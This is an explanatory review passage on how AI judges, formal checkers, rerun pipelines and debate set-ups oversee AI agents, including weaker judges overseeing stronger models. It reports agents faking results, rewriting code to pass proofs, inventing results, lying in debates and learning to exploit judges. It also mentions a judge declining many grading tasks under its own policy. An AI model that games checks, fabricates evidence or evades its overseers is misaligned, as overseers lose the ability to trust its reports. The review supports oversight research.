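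Zhou and colleagues argue that Python shows only what happens on particular inputs, while Dafny and Z3 can prove that a property holds for all of them. This is an advantage when checking a program that will run on many inputs. In FormalJudge, though, the facts are fixed before the solver starts, and the solver only has to check whether 750 ≤ 800 and whether March 15 comes before March 16. Python does that equally well. FormalJudge's lead therefore probably comes mostly from splitting the request into small questions and combining the answers by fixed rules, which a Python program could also do. Replacing Dafny with Python in FormalJudge would test this.

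The ground truth is another weakness. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each judged every record three times, and the majority vote became the label. Accuracy in the table therefore means agreement with a panel of AI judges, one of which was the model that FormalJudge used. If an agent's fake result fooled the panel, a judge that caught it would be marked wrong. The unaided Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with the panel on only 60% of the Agent-SafetyBench records, although it had cast a third of the panel's votes. This suggests that its verdicts depend heavily on how the question is presented.

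Zhou and colleagues also claim that an agent's explanations cannot sway FormalJudge, because the solver receives only facts. This is true of the solver, but a language model extracts some of those facts from the agent's record, and a misleading record can affect what it extracts. Zhou and colleagues report that the remaining errors come mainly from splitting up the request and extracting the facts, both of which the language model does. They also found that a small judge could use the method to detect deception by a much larger agent.

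FormalJudge's results can also serve as feedback to the agent. When Claude Opus 4.5, acting as the agent, received the specification and a list of its violations, its safety score on Agent-SafetyBench rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. An agent that can read the specification can more easily satisfy it, even where the specification is wrong.

### Requirements that resist translation

Budgets, dates and limits translate well into formal rules because checking them only means comparing values. The hard part is often finding the value. For a customer with an allergy, FormalJudge requires that the dish not contain the allergen. The logic is trivial, but a model first has to decide from a menu whether a sauce contains nuts.

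Other requirements use vague words, such as "polite", "reasonable" or "readable". A translator can replace "polite" with a list of forbidden words, but an insult may use none of them. The solver can then prove that the insult meets the translated requirement, even though it isn't polite.

Sometimes the instruction itself is ambiguous. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), judges label a translation undecidable when the available text does not settle how to read it. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving ambiguity in mathematical text is in general harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop and which no program can solve. Their result concerns the worst case and does not give an error rate for ordinary requests. A judge can often resolve an ambiguous request by asking the user.

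*SWE-Proof* (2026) describes tasks in which a model must fix a real software issue and prove the fix correct. Programs can check that a specification is consistent and that it holds on the tested inputs. They cannot check whether a proof about a simplified model of the code applies to the code that runs, whether the specification is strong enough to be useful, whether it matches the issue, or whether it gives away the answer. AI auditors judged those four questions. When models had to write the specifications themselves, the auditors rejected between a third and a half of them, and close to two thirds when a model did the whole task. The auditors can make mistakes, so these rates are estimates.

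A missing requirement is harder to notice than a wrong one. FormalJudge passes a record if every formula holds, so a request that the model did not translate into a formula cannot cause a failure. If the user in the Paris example had also asked for a refundable fare and the model had left that out, Z3 would still have accepted a non-refundable ticket.

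## PaperBench and the checking of scientific work and data analysis

A program can compare a hotel date with a flight date, but it can't use a formula to decide whether a scientist chose a sensible experiment. Scientific work usually includes both kinds of requirement, so a judge can test part of it with tools but has to use judgment for the rest.

### Tasks that a program can only partly check

In a semi-verifiable task, a program can check some criteria for quality, but others require judgment. Suppose an analyst reports that patients on a new drug recovered four days sooner than other patients. A judge can rerun the analyst's program to see whether it gives four days. But the program may leave out patients who quit the trial. Rerunning it won't show whether that is reasonable, because the answer depends on why they quit.

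*Good Benchmarks* (2026) offers a rough test for whether a task is well specified. If two experts read the description and each write a checking program, any solution that passes one should pass the other. The drug analysis fails this test because one expert might insist on including the patients who quit and the other might not. *Good Benchmarks* advises test designers to reject tasks with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun, but a judge of real work often has to grade such tasks.

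More information can settle some of these questions. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tasks that have one right answer once the missing context is known from tasks on which people would still disagree. The analyst made a mistake if the trial's protocol requires including everyone who started treatment, but two good statisticians may disagree if the protocol doesn't cover the case.

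### How PaperBench grades a replication

For *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked AI agents to replicate 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. The agents had to write all the code themselves, without looking at the papers' original code. Each agent submitted a folder with a script that should run every experiment. The researchers copied the folder to a fresh computer and ran the script there, so that result files left over from the agent's own session would not count.

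Each paper has a rubric, a tree that splits "the paper's core contributions have been reproduced" into smaller and smaller requirements. The splitting stops when an expert could grade a requirement in less than 15 minutes. Engineers drafted the rubrics and revised them with one of the paper's original authors, who also clarified details that the paper had left out. The 20 trees end in 8,316 requirements, each of which a submission passes or fails. Every higher level then gets a weighted average,

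s = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the score of a part and wᵢ its importance. The requirements at the ends of the tree are of three kinds, illustrated here by a paper on predicting what a language model will forget:

- Code development: the submission contains a correct implementation, such as code that generates a model's answers to a named test set and scores them.
- Execution: running the script carried out a step, such as evaluating one method in every configuration and recording the scores.
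- Result match: the output agrees with the paper, for example that removing one term from the method lowers its average score in every configuration.

The judge, a language model called o3-mini, grades execution and result requirements using the results of the rerun. For code requirements, it only reads the source code. It never runs anything itself, so it resembles an unaided judge that receives the result of one check. It ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten, so it sees only part of a large submission.

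For a result requirement, the judge sees the script, its log and the output files but not the rest of the source code. A program that only wrote the paper's numbers into a file could therefore pass, although it should fail the corresponding code requirements.

Partial credit can also make a replication look more successful than it was. Suppose a rubric tree gives code a weight of 2, and execution and results a weight of 1 each. A submission that passes three quarters of the code requirements and half of the execution requirements, but reproduces none of the results, scores (2 × 0.75 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 50%.

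### How closely the judge matched human graders

Starace and colleagues had people grade partial replications of five papers and compared the judge's decisions with the human grades. The judge's F1, averaged over passes and fails, was 0.83, against 0.49 for random guessing. The judge cost about $66 per submission, compared with an estimated $1,200 for a human expert. The table shows how the judge's accuracy, and the scores it gave, varied with the kind of requirement.

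| | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's F1 against human graders | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent (20 papers) | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Score of the best human attempts (3 papers) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The judge was most accurate when it could compare the output of a run with the paper, and least accurate when it could only read code. This is probably partly because comparing two numbers is easier than deciding whether a program is correct. Almost all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's credit came from code requirements, so its overall score of 21.0% depended mostly on the kind of decision the judge made least accurately.

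The comparison covers only five papers. Starace and colleagues treat the human grades as perfect, so the comparison does not show how often two experts would disagree. They recommend testing judges on submissions designed to fool them.

Some later work, such as *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), uses a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only the code requirements, without running the code. Starace and colleagues found that the scores of OpenAI's o1 model on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. A good score on the cheaper version is therefore a weak sign that the code would reproduce the paper's results.

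### Replication tests in 2026

Agents can now rerun code that researchers have released. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE-Bench, which tests this ability, as effectively saturated. Its own benchmark covers 100 machine-learning papers from 2025, many without released code. For each paper, the agent had to run an experiment and reproduce one number, chosen in advance, within a tolerance. One such number was an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images.

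Four agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, and the best rate for papers without code was 15%. None of the four agents used the strongest models of 2026, so these rates understate what AI could do that year.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, traces each reported number to the run that produced it. If the records are inconclusive, it writes a program to recompute the number from the saved outputs, but it never repeats the experiment. An attempt scores zero if its number was copied from the paper or written into the code, which closes the loophole in PaperBench's result requirements.

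Three people graded 396 of the attempts, with one person grading each attempt. The judge's F1 for recognising successful replications was 0.82. A judge that passed everything would have scored about 0.3, because successes were rare. PaperBench's similar F1 of 0.83 is for decisions on single requirements.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark by UniPat AI, extends replication to 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. It reruns every submission on a clean system without internet access. Fixed programs check units, file formats and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol grades requirements that need scientific interpretation. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, earned 59.08% of available credit on average but scored above 90% on only 13 tasks. On 71 tasks, no agent scored above 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded its own submissions, so any preference for its own approach could have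 raised its score.

A simulation can run without errors and give plausible numbers while modelling the wrong physical system, such as the wrong antenna. *PAPERBENCHX* therefore requires supporting records. If an agent claims that a calculation converged, meaning that its result settled to a stable value, the records have to show this. But convergence does not show that the agent modelled the right system.

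A judge's access to records can matter as much as its access to a program. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), agents planned how to assemble pieces of DNA, and Claude Mythos 5.1 regraded their work without seeing the original grades. Its verdicts matched the original grades 99.3% of the time on tasks with records of real experiments, but 84.4% of the time on the remaining construction tasks. It also declined to grade 63 of 450 attempts under its own safety policy. The agreement rates measure consistency rather than accuracy, since the original grades could also have been wrong.

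Scores in this field go out of date quickly. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), no agent fully reproduced a paper in PRBench, a physics benchmark, but those tests used models older than GPT-6 Astra. The top result on MLE-bench, where agents enter machine-learning contests, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% by February 2026.

### Judges of data analysis

Social scientists often publish their data and code, so a judge can rerun the analysis. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes agents that do this in Stata, MATLAB and R to assess whether a paper's results reproduce. The researchers ran each assessment twice and used the first result if both were wrong, which implies that a paper counted as correctly assessed if either run was right. A judge that was right half the time, independently on each run, would score 75% under that rule, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't choose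 the better run.

*OpenComputer* (2026) compares inspecting a result directly with judging it from a record of the agent's work, although its tasks involve using desktop software rather than analysing data. On 120 completed tasks, a fixed program that inspected the software's state agreed with human graders 113 times, while an AI judge that read the agent's actions and looked at screenshots agreed 95 times. The judge saw only a small part of a terminal window at a time and had to infer the rest. However, someone has to write the fixed program for each task.

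*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) uses a judge to classify the mistakes of agents that analyze data recorded over time. One type of mistake is a number that appears in neither the data nor the program's output, which a judge can check directly. Another is an unjustified assumption, such as that the data's average and variability stay constant. Deciding whether an assumption was justified can require knowing where the data came from. The judge agreed with human labels 90.3% of the time, but the researchers chose it as the best of five using those same labels, so it may agree slightly less often on new cases.

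A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and measuring only the accuracy of its verdicts can hide such mistakes. *Solver to System* (2026) tested whether models could recognise simulation programs that the researchers had deliberately broken. A human expert reviewed 20 correct rejections, including ten by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found false claims about the code in four of those ten. An AI judge found false claims in six.

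Agreement is weaker when the judge has to assess a whole study. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), agents try to replicate social and behavioural studies. The judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.659 when it ran on GPT-4o and 0.525 when it ran on the newer GPT-5. One agent loaded the wrong data file, and rerunning its program would repeat the mistake, much as a second call to a faulty tool can repeat a false result.

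Some AI judges also score analysis too generously. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that an AI judge scored analyses of business cases an average of 6.4 percentage points higher than human graders did. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54, close to the agreement between independent human graders.

### Whether a cited source supports the claim

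Research reports are easier to check when they cite sources, because the writer has named the evidence. After splitting a report into claims, as FActScore and SAFE do, a judge has to check whether each cited source exists and supports the claim.

Programs can do most of the first job. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) checked details such as authors, years and identifiers, and exact matching settled 94.1% of them. An AI judge labelled the rest and agreed with a human on 80.4% of a sample. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. For example, it marked a preprint's identifier as wrong where the human recognised an earlier version of the same paper.

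Deciding whether a source supports a claim needs more judgment. In *EverydayBench* (2026), two people and GPT-5.4 rated whether web pages supported 90 claims. The model's agreement with the people averaged 0.709 on weighted kappa, which treats near misses as less serious, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.810.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) makes the judge's decision easier by attaching a word-for-word quotation to each medical claim, so the judge only compares two short texts. On 70 pairs, kappa was 0.86 between the judge and one annotator, 0.81 between the judge and the other, and 0.85 between the two annotators. Whenever the judge and an annotator disagreed, the judge gave the lower rating.

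The errors went the other way in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026). When an AI judge and researchers both decided whether a report's sources fully supported its claims, their verdicts matched in 69% of cases. For individual citations, the figure was 75%. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge said a claim was fully supported and the researchers said it was not. Agreement rose to 75% and 81% when the study excluded one system whose claims were hard to interpret, so vague reports may be harder to judge than plainly wrong ones.

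A report with perfect citations can still be poor, and experts often disagree about overall quality. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts who compared the same pair of AI-written research reports preferred the same one only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, but the 95% interval ran from 54% to 80%, based on 50 human judgments of ten pairs of reports.

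How researchers measure agreement also affects the result. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), annotators read the judge's scores and reasoning and marked 97.5% as reasonable. People may accept a score they would not have chosen, so this figure is not comparable with studies in which people grade first. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), the F1 between judges and human annotators was 0.72 to 0.76 for pass-or-fail decisions and 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was possible.

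### Two papers with working code and weak research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions with no correct result known in advance. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, and asked some of the original researchers to review the papers the agents wrote. One question was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model that works with tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a budget for computing.

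The agents did all the engineering. They repaired failing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script to reproduce all their results. A rerun in the style of PaperBench would probably have confirmed most of their numbers. The reviewers still scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

In the paper about tables, the agent tried several ways of using the model's internal signals to detect changed data. None worked, and it concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Rerunning the code would show that the same attempts failed, but not that every other attempt would. In the paper about personalities, the reviewer objected that the agent appeared to have hand-picked its main traits and that one of its measures might be circular. Both are design problems, and the program could run perfectly despite them.

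The agents also had AI reviewers. One, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones and mostly gave a "Weak Reject". The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking their experiments. Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

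Judges that only read research papers have made worse mistakes. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one system whose AI reviewers gave its papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported results. The main agent, which they had told to double-check, caught all five. Checking the records worked well for this kind of error but could not fix a weak design.

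Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Reviewers' decisions also vary. When two committees at the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although the model used more realistic data. Models released since then may do better.

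### What tools can check in each field

| Field | What tools can check | What needs judgment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning replication | Whether the code runs and gives the reported number | Whether code follows the paper's method | Judge's F1 was 0.94 for results and 0.72 for code (Starace and colleagues), and 0.82 for whole attempts (Salunkhe and colleagues) |
| Scientific simulation | Units, tolerances and convergence | Whether the model represents the right physical system | Best agent earned 59% of the credit but fully reproduced 14% of tasks (*PAPERBENCHX*) |
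| DNA assembly | Agreement with experimental records | Designs without such records | Two gradings agreed on 99.3% of attempts with records and 84.4% of the rest (*BenchBench-Cloning*) |
| Social science | Whether the published code gives the published result | Whether the data and method answer the question | Correlation with human scores was 0.53 to 0.66 (*ReplicatorBench*) |
| Time-series analysis | Whether numbers come from the data or program | Whether assumptions are justified | Judge matched 90.3% of human labels (*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*) |
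| Research reports | Whether a source exists and contains the quoted words | Whether it supports the claim, and what is missing | Judge and researchers agreed on 75% of citations (*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*) |
| New research | Whether the experiments ran and the numbers are real | Whether the design is sound and the conclusion follows | Experts rejected both papers despite working code (Kirgis and colleagues) |

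## Whether tools let a weaker judge oversee a stronger model

The experts who rejected the two AI-written papers knew their field well enough to see what was wrong. A judge often has less skill than the model it grades, either because a cheaper model does the grading or because the graded model outperforms any available judge. Researchers call the general problem of supervising systems that may surpass their supervisors at most relevant skills "scalable oversight". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such methods in production.

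Tools might help because a program gives the same output whoever runs it. The argument that they let a weaker judge oversee a stronger model has four premises:

1. Checking a claim takes less skill than producing it.
2. The tool's result does not depend on the model being judged.
3. The checks cover what matters.
4. The judge requests the right checks and follows their results.

The judge catches an error only if some check would expose it, the judge runs that check, the tool reports the right result and the judge acts on it. Suppose the chances are 80%, 80%, 95% and 90%, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The judge then catches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 55% of errors. For tools to let a weaker judge oversee a stronger model, this rate must not fall as the model improves. The tool's 95% probably won't fall, but the other three chances could.

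### Checking takes less skill than producing

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can require an enormous search, but checking a proposed route only requires following it and marking off each point. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes reward models that were built on Pythia-1B, a small language model, and learned to tell correct cycles from incorrect ones. They did this almost perfectly on new networks but could not produce a single correct cycle themselves.

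The evidence from harder tasks is positive but weaker. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult maths problems step by step. They consistently labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. A model that marked every step as correct would score its own success rate, so the higher scores show some ability to spot errors. But each judge was as strong as the model it judged.

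Checking may be no easier than answering when the question is factual. A judge without a source needs the same knowledge to confirm that a poet was born in 1912 as to say when she was born. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no advantage for checking over answering on a set of factual questions, and another that found cases in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

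Writing a checking program can also be harder than solving the task. A solver needs one correct answer, while the program has to accept every correct answer, including ones its writer never considered. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents write such programs without seeing the solutions that will be used to test the programs. They can try a program only on solutions they make up themselves, so they may not notice that it mishandles an approach they didn't think of.

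Tools partly address both objections. With the right document, the judge can compare two texts instead of remembering the date. To reject an answer, it needs only one input on which that answer fails. Accepting an answer is still harder, because the judge has to know that it has checked everywhere an error could be.

### The tool's result does not depend on the judged model

Suppose a strong model claims that its program sorts any list. The judge runs it on 3, 1, 2 and gets 1, 3, 2. This result shows that the claim is false, however persuasive the model's explanation is.

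The judged model can still influence what the tool receives, because it may have written the tests, log files or web page that the judge consults. The problem is worse if one model controls both the claim and the check. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) includes a trial in which an agent had to prove programs correct in Dafny, with no restrictions on how. When its proofs were unsound, the agent had rewritten the code in 57% of cases, restated the goal using invented library functions in 35%, and relied on an explicit assumption in 8%. Dafny had therefore checked a changed version of the original problem.

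The obvious remedy is to freeze the code and the specification before the proving starts. But someone still has to write the specification, and a weak judge may write a poor one.

A check can still be useful when the same model does the work and checks it. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), comparing a model's attempts at one task reveals where they disagree, a checker can concentrate on one claim at a time, and notes on past failures suggest where to look. But if every attempt contains the same mistake and nobody examines that claim, the mistake goes undetected.

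### The checks cover what matters

Judges do best when one requirement matches one tool call. In a test from *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), error rates were lowest for checking whether a particular value was right (5.9%) and whether the required sections existed (7.0%). In both cases, the agent's action leaves a record that the judge can find. Requirements that link several pieces of evidence were harder. In a second test, a judge working from a saved snapshot erred on 36.7% of the requirements to reconcile linked data, compared with 10.0% for a rival judge.

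Official tests can miss a requirement stated explicitly in the task. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a program that earned its reward despite violating the task's acceptance condition. The paper's judge found and saved an input on which the program violates this condition, so anyone can reproduce the failure.

A more serious objection is that a stronger model's advantage may lie mostly in work that no tool can check, such as choosing an experiment. A weak judge could confirm every number and still not know whether the experiment made sense. Tool checks can at least leave less to judge. Agent-as-a-Verifier's reports also list the points it could not settle, so a person knows where to look, but those may be the points on which the judge most needs help.

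### The judge asks for the right checks and follows the results

A program that compares dates doesn't help a judge that never thinks to compare the hotel date with the flight date. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) studies this problem in smaller or more compressed versions of models. When a task comes without reliable tests, the model has to write its own, and compression may damage that ability too. Choosing among several programs then fails for one of three reasons: none of the programs is right, the tests don't separate the right ones from the wrong ones, or the selection rule doesn't use the test results. A weak judge with a perfect interpreter can still fail in the last two ways.

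The stronger model can also influence where the judge looks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an experiment in which a single adviser argued for an answer while a human asked questions. Many of the human's mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Even a judge that finds the evidence may not follow it, as when Claude Opus 4.7 deferred to a false expert note.

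One reply is to give the judge less discretion by fixing the list of checks in advance and having a program reject any work that fails one. This works for hotel dates, but with strict tools it may reject almost everything. In a test of Nagini, a sound checker for Python programs, an agent added the annotations that the tool needs. With these, 98% of the programs reached the checker, but it proved only 2%.

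### Verified quotations in debate

An experiment on whether tools let a weaker judge oversee a stronger model needs a judged model that is better at the task than the judge. It also needs to test the same judge without tools, to show whether the tools made the difference. TIR-Judge's parity with some larger judges and the benchmark scores of Zhang and colleagues' 4B verifier do not meet these conditions. They measure how often a small judge is right about a set of answers, which may have come from models no stronger than the judge.

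Early experiments used debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. They could quote from it, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

AI judges chose the correct one of two answers in 76% of debates, compared with 48% when they had only the question and the answers. Human judges scored 88% with debates and 60% without them. The best AI judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story the questions were about.

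The quotations mattered more than the arguments. Without quotations, accuracy fell because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges that saw only the quotations did better than judges that saw both quotations and arguments, so the arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer. Some judges believed unverified quotations even though they were told to trust only verified ones. Verification shows only that the words are in the story, and a debater can choose words that mislead out of context.

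The judge in these debates reasoned as well as the debaters and was weaker only because it hadn't read the story. The experiment therefore shows that checked evidence can make up for missing information, but not that it can make up for weaker reasoning.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate itself on nine tasks, with judges ranging from much weaker models to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three reading tasks, the judges couldn't see the article but could rely on verified quotations from it. Debate helped every judge except the weakest on these tasks, but giving the judge the whole article worked better.

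On the mathematics, logic and general knowledge tasks, the judges had the same information as the debaters and no tool to check the arguments. Debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. GPT-3.5 improved by a statistically significant amount, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not, and the weakest judge did worse with debate.

Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-puzzle debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's case. A program could have settled these puzzles, but Kenton and colleagues left tool use by judges to future work.

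### When a weak judge checks the critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a simpler kind of debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposes an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, agrees or disagrees. A weaker model reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is right. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles, so programs could determine whether an answer was actually right.

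The table compares this with a version in which the proposer argues without a critic. The gain is measured in macro-F1, and the last column shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge worked through the problem itself, first without the critic and then with one.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone (strong model, judge) | Gain from critic, in points | Judge did its own checking |
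|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two gains could be due to chance. Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers, cutting false passes by 7 to 10 points. Gemini 3 Flash benefited even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight, so a large skill gap did not make oversight impossible.

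Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Both conditions failed for the last two pairs, so we can't tell from the experiment which matters more. Every strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two whose criticism didn't help, so the first premise isn't enough to make oversight work.

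These experiments measure oversight of a stronger model, but they don't give the judge tools. A judge with a code interpreter could have run the critic's counterexamples. That might have most helped the judges that merely summarised the critic.

Other results without tools are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main finding in its title. It also cites a study in which training with a weaker judge made a model better at mathematics, though the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

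*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that weakening the judge during training made its verdicts much less robust when there was only a single critique. When the first model could also rebut the critique, the trained model became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But the weaker judge's verdicts started out less accurate and deteriorated at a similar rate, so the rebuttal only partly made up for the judge's weakness.

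### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a tool-using judge that reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI. Many earlier AI reviewers read only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code, so they could miss, for example, that another file depended on the old behaviour.

Trębacz and colleagues had GPT-5 review code with access to the whole project and the ability to run code. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than without them, and training it specifically for review improved it further. Human raters assessed its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Because GPT-5 got both capabilities at once, the comparison can't separate the benefit of running code from that of reading more of it.

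False alarms matter because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where each C is a cost. Suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes, that reading and checking any comment takes 5, and that a false alarm wastes another 10. A reviewer that is right half the time saves 20 minutes per comment. One that is right a tenth of the time loses 8, and the break-even point is about 21%. A weak reviewer that catches many real bugs can therefore still be worse than none. OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms.

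The reviewer also found a large share of the known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens that the code's author had used. Giving it more tokens mainly reduced false alarms. But an earlier reviewer had found the known bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test doesn't cover bugs that both the earlier reviewer and the people missed. As the token budget shrank, the reviewer's performance also fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

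The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on AI-written code. The rate of code changes is a rough measure of effectiveness, since an author may follow a bad suggestion or ignore a good one.

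None of this shows a weaker judge overseeing a stronger model, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks, but that there is no clean way to measure this.

### Larger agents and a small judge with a formal checker

Weaker judges tend to do worse as the work they judge gets harder to assess. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four games in which every method of oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges of programs written by Haiku. The judges scored the programs without running them, and tests established which ones worked. When the judges had more programs to choose from, Haiku's choices became significantly less reliable, while Sonnet's held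 up better. Neither judge was weaker than the model it judged, so a weaker one might have done worse.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing whether tools let a weaker judge oversee a stronger model. They used four sizes of Qwen-2.5 (7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters) as both judges and agents, and tested all 16 combinations with and without FormalJudge. For each size of agent, the judges read 200 records in which the agent had faked a result and 200 in which it had not.

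Without the checker, the judges' accuracy fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest. With it, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and the 7B judge was more than 90% accurate on the 72B agents. If these figures hold up, the checker helped more as the agents became stronger, as the argument predicts.

The cause is uncertain. The judge in the paper's main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5, is far stronger than any of the Qwen agents, yet its accuracy without tools also fell, from 71.3% on the 7B agent's records to 63.2% on the 72B agent's. The small Qwen judges without the checker did about as well as Opus, or better. Larger agents' records may be harder for any judge, or the two experiments may have used different mixes of records.

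Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to larger agents inventing more convincing evidence. But in a separate test on other tasks, they found that elaborate fabrications were easier to detect than simple omissions, because the fabrications left more traces. It is therefore unclear which feature of the larger agents' records misled the judges.

As in the main experiment, the gain may come from splitting up the question rather than from formal logic. Zhou and colleagues also didn't train the agents to get past the checker. An agent rewarded for passing could learn which facts the 7B judge checks in its record, keep those consistent and lie about the rest.
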